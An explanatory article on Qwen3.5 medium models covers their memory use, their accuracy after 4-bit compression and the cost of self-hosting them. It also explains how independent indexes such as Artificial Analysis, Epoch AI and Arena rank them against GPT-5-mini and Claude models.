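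Long texts need more than 20% extra memory. An ordinary language model stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to generate the next one. The Qwen3.5 models replace many of the layers that do this with Gated Delta Networks, which keep a fixed-size summary. This saves memory, but the remaining ordinary layers still need more as the text gets longer.

VentureBeat reported that 35B can handle more than a million tokens on a graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The 4-bit weights leave about 14.5 GB free, or 14.5 kilobytes for each of a million tokens. The claim also relies on compressing the stored results to 4 bits, and VentureBeat doesn't report testing the model's accuracy at that length.

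NVIDIA's sample command for a 4-bit version of 122B uses a single card, while Vultr, a company that rents out computers, describes running the uncompressed model on eight NVIDIA B200 cards. Eight is far more than the weights require, so the set-up is probably meant for many users at once.

### Accuracy after compression

Compressing a model to 4 bits means rounding each parameter to one of at most 16 values. To reduce the rounding error, the software splits the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scale, so the values are closer together in blocks with smaller parameters. The rounding still introduces small errors into every calculation.

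NVIDIA (2026) tested 122B at 8 bits and at 4 bits:

| Test | 8 bits | 4 bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 75.90 | 75.55 | −0.35 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.37 | 86.77 | −0.60 |
| SciCode | 42.16 | 41.79 | −0.37 |
| AA-LCR | 65.50 | 67.13 | +1.63 |
| IFBench | 70.91 | 70.80 | −0.11 |

The average change is practically zero. The drop on GPQA Diamond is about one question out of 198, and the rise on AA-LCR is almost certainly luck, since rounding shouldn't improve a model. These results support the claim in VentureBeat's article that compression is "near-lossless", at least for the 122B model on tests like these.

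However, NVIDIA compared the 4-bit version with an 8-bit version, not with the original 16-bit weights. Most of the 8-bit scores are close to what Alibaba and Artificial Analysis reported for 122B, but the IFBench score is about 5 points lower. That may be because NVIDIA limited answers to 64,000 tokens and used a lower temperature than Qwen recommends. Compression to 8 bits could also have contributed.

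The table doesn't include an agentic test either. NVIDIA lists the telecom part of TAU2-Bench among its evaluation datasets but gives no score for it. Small errors could matter more in an agentic test, because one wrong function call can spoil a long task.

NVIDIA's version is also made for its Blackwell cards, so it won't suit many of the older server cards with 80 GB. Alibaba has released its own 4-bit versions of 122B, 27B and 35B in a different format. NVIDIA's scores don't show how accurate Alibaba's versions are, and a smaller model may lose more accuracy from the same compression.

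### When owned hardware pays off

Buying a computer saves money once

$$\text{number of requests} > \frac{\text{price of the computer}}{\text{hosted cost per request} - \text{electricity per request}}.$$

Suppose a computer that can run 35B costs $4,000 and lasts three years. If it draws 500 watts and takes 20 seconds to handle the example request, the electricity costs about $0.0004 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. These round numbers are for illustration and leave out repairs and the owner's time.

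| Hosted model that the computer replaces | Hosted cost per request | Requests per day to break even | Hours of work per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, Singapore | $0.0018 | about 2,600 | 14.5 |
| 35B, cheap outside host | $0.0034 | about 1,200 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.0065 | about 600 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $0.0600 | about 60 | 0.3 |

At Flash's Virginia price, the computer would need to work about 45 hours a day, so it could never pay for itself by handling one request at a time. Hosts can charge so little because they serve many users together. A computer has to read the active parameters from memory to write a token, and a busy server can use one read for many users' tokens, while a home computer usually uses it for one person's.

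Owning the hardware makes much more financial sense when it replaces Claude, but only for tasks that the 35B model does well enough. If the user has to redo half of the work with Claude, the computer takes twice as long to pay for itself.

122B needs a server card, which many users would rent. At an assumed $2 an hour, renting one costs $48 a day. The same money would pay for about 4,600 example requests to 122B at Alibaba's Singapore price, 16,000 at its Virginia price or 800 to Claude. A company with steady traffic could send 4,600 requests a day, but one that uses the model only during office hours probably wouldn't.

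Companies often run a model privately mainly for reasons other than cost. VentureBeat points out that they can process confidential documents without sending them to an outside service. Downloaded weights also stay available as long as the owner keeps them. OpenAI, by contrast, has already deprecated GPT-5-mini, so a company that built a product around it will have to test a replacement.

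## How did independent evaluators rank the models?

Independent rankings put the best Qwen medium models about level with GPT-5-mini. On the composite that Artificial Analysis used when the models came out, 27B, 122B and GPT-5-mini scored within a point of each other, and 35B scored about four points lower. Epoch AI's composite puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini slightly above Flash, but the margins of error are larger than the gaps.

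### How the Intelligence Index combines tests

Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same set of tests and publishes a weighted average, the Intelligence Index. If a model scores $s_i$ on test $i$, and the test has weight $w_i$, its index score is

$$I = \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

where the weights add up to 1. The company changes the tests and weights every few months, so a score is only comparable with others from the same version.

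Version 4.0, which Artificial Analysis used from January to June 2026, gave a quarter of the weight to each of four groups:

| Group | Tests in version 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA (office work), the phone-company part of TAU2-Bench |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard, SciCode |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt (physics problems) |
| General | IFBench, AA-LCR, AA-Omniscience (factual questions) |

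In GDPval-AA, which has no answer key, models prepare work such as presentations and analyses, and another model compares their results in pairs. Each model's wins and losses determine its rating, as in chess. Recent versions of the index convert a rating $R$ into a score of $(R-500)/2000$, limited to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 25%.

The index consists mainly of English text, so it leaves out translation, where GPT-5-mini did better, and most image tasks, where Alibaba reports Qwen's widest leads. Artificial Analysis tests image tasks separately. Its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports a score of 75% for 27B on MMMU-Pro, the same as in Alibaba's table.

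### Scores at release

| Model | Index score, version 4.0 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 |
| 27B | 42 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 42 |
| 122B | 41.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning | 41.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 39 |
| 35B | 37.1 |
| 27B, no reasoning | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, July 2025 version | 30 |

The scores for 122B and 35B come from copies of the company's data on Dataconomy, and GPT-5-mini's score comes from Design for Online. The other scores are rounded figures that Artificial Analysis published in April.

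27B did well for its size. It matched both 122B, which has more than four times as many parameters, and OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 at the default reasoning level. Without reasoning, it scored as high as 35B did with reasoning.

The order of 27B, 122B and GPT-5-mini means little, because the gaps are too small. A model's score on Terminal-Bench Hard has a standard error of about 7 points. If that test made up half of the coding group, its error alone would move the index by

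$$0.125 \times 7 \approx 0.9 \text{ points},$$

which is more than the 0.4 points between 122B and GPT-5-mini. 35B's deficit of about 4 points is harder to put down to chance.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's place on this version is less certain. When version 4.0 launched, The Decoder reported that the top three models were GPT-5.2 with 50, Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 48. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already available but wasn't in the top three, so it can't have scored more than 48. It was therefore at most about 6 points ahead of 122B, and it may have been level or behind.

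The near-tie between 122B and GPT-5-mini also conceals large differences on single tests. Artificial Analysis' scores for seven of the ten tests allow a rough check of how much the choice of tests matters:

| Measure | 122B | 35B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of seven tests | 59.7 | 56.1 | 55.3 |
| The same without the phone-company test | 54.1 | 50.6 | 53.1 |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.0 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 41.2 |

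Leaving out one test cuts 122B's lead over GPT-5-mini from 4.4 points to 1.0 and moves 35B from slightly ahead to 2.5 points behind. The full index is less favourable to the Qwen models than the plain average, so GPT-5-mini probably did better on some of the other three tests (GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt). The index's unequal weights could also explain part of the difference.

Artificial Analysis used an older Qwen model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to play the customers in the phone-company test. Its messages may have been easier for the Qwen agents to interpret than for GPT-5-mini, which could have raised the Qwen scores without reflecting better customer service. No published run with a different customer model shows whether this mattered, but Alibaba also found a Qwen lead on the full benchmark, so the choice of customer model probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

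### Why the same models scored lower later

By autumn 2026, the index scores of the Qwen models had fallen by almost half, although the open weights were the same.

| Version | In use in 2026 | 122B | 27B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June | 41.6 | 42 | 37.1 |
| 4.1.1 | August to September | 33 | – | 30 |
| 4.3.2 | September to October | – | 23 (estimate) | 19 (estimate) |

The scores for version 4.1.1 come from Artificial Analysis for 122B and Artificial Analysis for 35B, and those for version 4.3.2 from Artificial Analysis.

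The main reason is that the company replaced tests on which models already scored highly. Version 4.1 dropped IFBench, where 122B had scored 75.7, and the phone-company test, where it had scored 93.6. It added a test of customer service at a bank and raised the weight of the agent tests from 25% to 34%. Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond, where 122B had scored above 80. It added GDP.pdf, which tests models on questions about long professional documents, and AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects that each span several weeks and thousands of files.

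Some of the new tests also have stricter marking. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of them. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion and the chances are independent. It then passes only

$$0.9^{13} \approx 0.25,$$

or about a quarter of the tasks. In practice a model's mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so it would pass somewhat more. But a low score on such a test doesn't mean that most of the work was wrong.

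The published weights show where 27B's 23 points on version 4.3.2 came from:

| Test | Weight | 27B's score | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | 5% | 78 | 3.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 24 | 2.4 |
| CritPt | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| All other tests | 75% | about 22 on average | 16.6 |

Qwen3.5-27B scored well on the long-document test, which counted for only 5% of the index. CritPt counted for 10% but added almost nothing to the model's index score.

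Artificial Analysis marks both scores on version 4.3.2 as estimates and says its own evaluation is still to come, so these scores are weaker evidence than those on version 4.0. 27B led 35B on both versions, by about 5 points on version 4.0 and by 4 on version 4.3.2.

Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0.1 of its index, which uses nine tests and no longer includes GDPval-AA, SciCode or AA-LCR. The company gives no index score for 35B on its current page and recommends the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead.

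### Negative scores for factual knowledge

On AA-Omniscience, 27B scores −44 and 35B scores −48 on a scale from −100 to 100. A model gains a point for each correct answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets nothing if it declines to answer. 27B therefore gave 44 more wrong answers than right ones for every 100 questions.

Two quantities determine the score. Let $a$ be the share of questions the model answers correctly. Let $h$ be its hallucination rate, which is how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't get a question right. Then

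$$\text{score} = 100\,\bigl(a - h(1-a)\bigr).$$

In February 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the 397B model had an accuracy of 30% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The formula gives $30 - 0.88 \times 70 = -31.6$, which matches the published score of −32. The older Qwen3-235B-A22B scored −48, with an accuracy of 22% and a hallucination rate of 90%. The 397B model scored higher mainly because it answered more questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer almost as often as the older model did.

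If 27B and 35B also had hallucination rates of 88%, their scores would imply accuracies of about 23% and 21%. The two models would then have similar factual recall, and both would answer most of the questions they should decline.

GPT-5 at medium reasoning scored −10 in the same April comparison, far better than 27B's −42. The gap doesn't necessarily reflect much greater knowledge, since GPT-5 could have scored −10 with 40% accuracy and an 83% hallucination rate, or with 25% accuracy and a 47% hallucination rate. In either case, a user would get fewer confident errors from GPT-5.

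Artificial Analysis attributes the low scores mainly to size and argues that longer reasoning can't make up for facts a small model never stored. The difference between the 397B model (−30 in April) and 27B fits that explanation. But 27B scores higher than 35B despite having fewer total parameters, so size can't be the only factor.

A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat all of these models, although it would be useless. Under this scoring rule, a model with a probability $p$ of being right gains $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average by answering, so it should answer only when $p$ is above one half. The Qwen models evidently answer when $p$ is far lower. For factual questions, giving them a document or a search tool is safer than relying on their memory.

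The negative scores don't directly lower the index because, since version 4.1, it has counted accuracy and the avoidance of hallucinations as separate scores, neither of which can fall below zero. With the assumed accuracy of 23% and hallucination rate of 88%, 27B would get 2.9 of the 15 points available for these scores in version 4.3.2.

### How newer models compare

The table uses version 4.1.1, with each model at its best setting and with reasoning off or at its lowest level.

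| Model | Best setting | No or minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52 | 35 |
| 122B | 33 | 28 |
| 35B | 30 | 24 |

Claude Sonnet 5's scores are in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*.

Qwen3.8-27B is the same size as Qwen3.5-27B but beats Qwen3.5-122B even without reasoning. Willison (2026) called it "truly astonishing" in August and noted that its score of 52 equalled that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It was also one point behind two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. In about six months, Alibaba had raised the score at this size by far more than the gaps between its medium models in February.

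Anthropic's models improved too. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* lists scores of 30 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for the small Qwen3.5-9B on version 4.3 of the index. The estimate for 27B is 23 on version 4.3.2, which changed only how the company judged and scaled two tests with a combined weight of 25%. Even a 100-point shift in both ratings would have changed the index by only 1.25 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was therefore probably well ahead of 27B, which mattered more to a buyer in February than Claude Sonnet 4.5's exact position.

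Alibaba's larger models remained behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis reported that Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, scored 40 on version 4.3, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Artificial Analysis can average scores because it runs every model on the same tests. Epoch AI combines results from many sources, and most models have scores for only some of the tests, so a plain average would favour models tested on easy ones.

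The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test at the same time. A standard way to write such a model is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(C-D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the test's difficulty and $k$ describes how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI infers the difficulties from models that have taken several of the same tests, so nobody has to set them by hand.

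An invented example shows how this works. Model A scores 80% on an easy test, and model B scores 50% on a hard one. They have no test in common, but model C took both and scored 90% on the easy test and 40% on the hard one. With $k = 1$, the difference in capability between two models on the same test is the difference between their values of $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the score:

$$C_C - C_A = \ln 9 - \ln 4 \approx 0.81, \qquad C_B - C_C = \ln 1 - \ln\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.41.$$

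B is therefore rated 1.22 units above A, although its percentage was 30 points lower. The method depends on the linking results, so if a fault in the run had made C do unusually badly on the hard test, B would be rated too highly.

Epoch AI then fits all the models and tests together and converts the result to a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table below gives Epoch AI's scores from a data set that includes models released as late as June 2026.

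| Model | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153.4 | 150.3 to 160.2 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147.3 to 156.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus (hosted 397B) | 147.0 | 143.8 to 152.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 144.2 to 152.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 145.8 | 143.1 to 151.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, July 2025 reasoning version | 145.0 | 141.9 to 151.9 |
| Flash | 144.1 | 140.9 to 149.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 139.3 to 147.4 |
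| gpt-oss-120b | 140.6 | 135.5 to 146.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5-mini by 1.0 point and Flash by 2.7. One would expect the reverse order from Alibaba's vision table, where 35B beats both American models on 33 of the 34 tests they share. But the ranges overlap too much to establish the order of these three models.

The gaps may be less uncertain than the ranges suggest. GPT-5 has a range of 9 points even though its score is one of the two fixed points of the scale, so part of the uncertainty seems to apply to the whole scale and would move all the models up or down together. Even so, a gap of 2.7 points is modest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.5 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored another 6.6 points higher.

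The data set lists 27B without a score. The stronger medium models, 27B and 122B, may fall between Flash and the 397B model. If so, they would be within about 3 points of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could score above or below GPT-5-mini.

Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* supports placing at least one of them near the lower end. It lists an open Alibaba model released on 24 February 2026 with a rounded score of 144, the same as Flash's. That model is probably 27B, the one with that release date in the other data set.

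When Flash came out, it ranked 28th of the 165 models Epoch AI was tracking. It now shares 106th place with seven others, out of 248. Epoch AI has since added 83 models and Flash has dropped 78 places, so most of the added models must be stronger.

Not all of Alibaba's later small models improved as much as Qwen3.8-27B did on the Intelligence Index. Qwen3.6 Flash, from April 2026, has an ECI of 144.8, 0.6 points above Qwen3.5 Flash. The larger Qwen3.7-Max, from May, reached 153.2, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

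### Did 35B really surpass Qwen3-235B?

Alibaba said at launch that 35B had surpassed the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. On version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, 35B scored 37 and the older model scored 30, which strongly supports this claim. In Epoch AI's data, however, Flash is 0.8 points below the older model.

That small deficit isn't stable. On Epoch AI's newer page for Flash, an open Alibaba model from 25 July 2025 scores 143, one point below Flash. The date and scores suggest it is the same reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B. New results and recalculation can evidently change the order of models this close.

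Their scores on single tests explain why one index finds a clear winner and the other finds them nearly level:

| Test | Flash | Alibaba's July 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (factual questions) | 20% | 40% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest maths) | 84% | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82% | 80% |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | 20% | 9% |
| Vending-Bench 2 (running a simulated business) | $463 | −$11 |

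The older model answers twice as many of the factual questions correctly. Flash, the newer model, is better at the puzzles and at managing a task over many steps, and the two are close on maths and science. An index with many agentic tests, such as version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, will therefore favour Flash. Alibaba's claim holds for agentic work, but someone who needs factual answers from memory might still prefer the older model.

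### What people preferred

Unlike benchmarks, Arena (2026), a site formerly called LMArena, measures whether people like a model's answers. A user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes.

Its general text ranking had 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes on 22 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, and the tenth model scored 1,501. The top ten did not include GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or any Qwen3.5 medium model.

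Flash has a rating of 1,238 in a branch of the site where people judge websites that the models have built. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that voters see the result even if it contains errors, so a page that fails to work usually costs the model the vote. One of Google's open Gemma 4 models has 1,364. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the Gemma model's website to Flash's with probability

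$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(1238-1364)/400}} \approx 0.67,$$

or about two times in three. The best model in this ranking has 1,820 and would beat Flash about 97% of the time. By comparison, the leader of the general text ranking would beat the tenth model only 54% of the time.

Gemma and Flash have different website ratings even though Epoch AI gives both an ECI of 144, so models with equal overall capability can evidently differ in how well they build websites that people like. The page has no website ratings for GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show how people would rank them against Flash.

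Ratings based on few votes need caution. When two models are evenly matched, each rating point changes the expected win rate by about 0.14 percentage points. The 95% margin of error after $n$ votes is therefore roughly

$$\pm\frac{680}{\sqrt{n}}$$

rating points, or about 39 points after 300 votes and 12 after 3,000. Less popular models can spend months with margins too wide to separate them from dozens of others.

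### Why the rankings disagree

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI both rank the 397B model above GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini above the 35B model or its hosted version, Flash. Their results appear to conflict mostly when the 122B model on one index is compared with Flash on the other. Claude also beat both GPT-5-mini and Flash on each of Vals AI's two coding tests.

The larger disagreement is with Alibaba's tables, where 35B beats GPT-5-mini on 57 of 72 tests. More than half of those wins (34) are on images and video, which have little or no weight in the Intelligence Index. Another nine are on tool use and web search, but version 4.0 of the index had only two agent tests. On the remaining 28 language tests, 35B beats GPT-5-mini on half. An index made up mostly of such language tests could easily score the two models equally, or GPT-5-mini slightly higher.

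A weighted average also reflects the size of each loss, such as 35B's large one on AA-LCR (part of version 4.0), while a count of wins does not.

The two indexes also handle reasoning differently. Artificial Analysis scores each setting separately, and 122B's score on version 4.1.1 drops from 33 to 28 when reasoning is off. Epoch AI lists the same ECI of 145.8 for GPT-5-mini at the minimal, low, medium and high settings. A customer who uses the minimal setting to save money shouldn't expect performance that matches this score.
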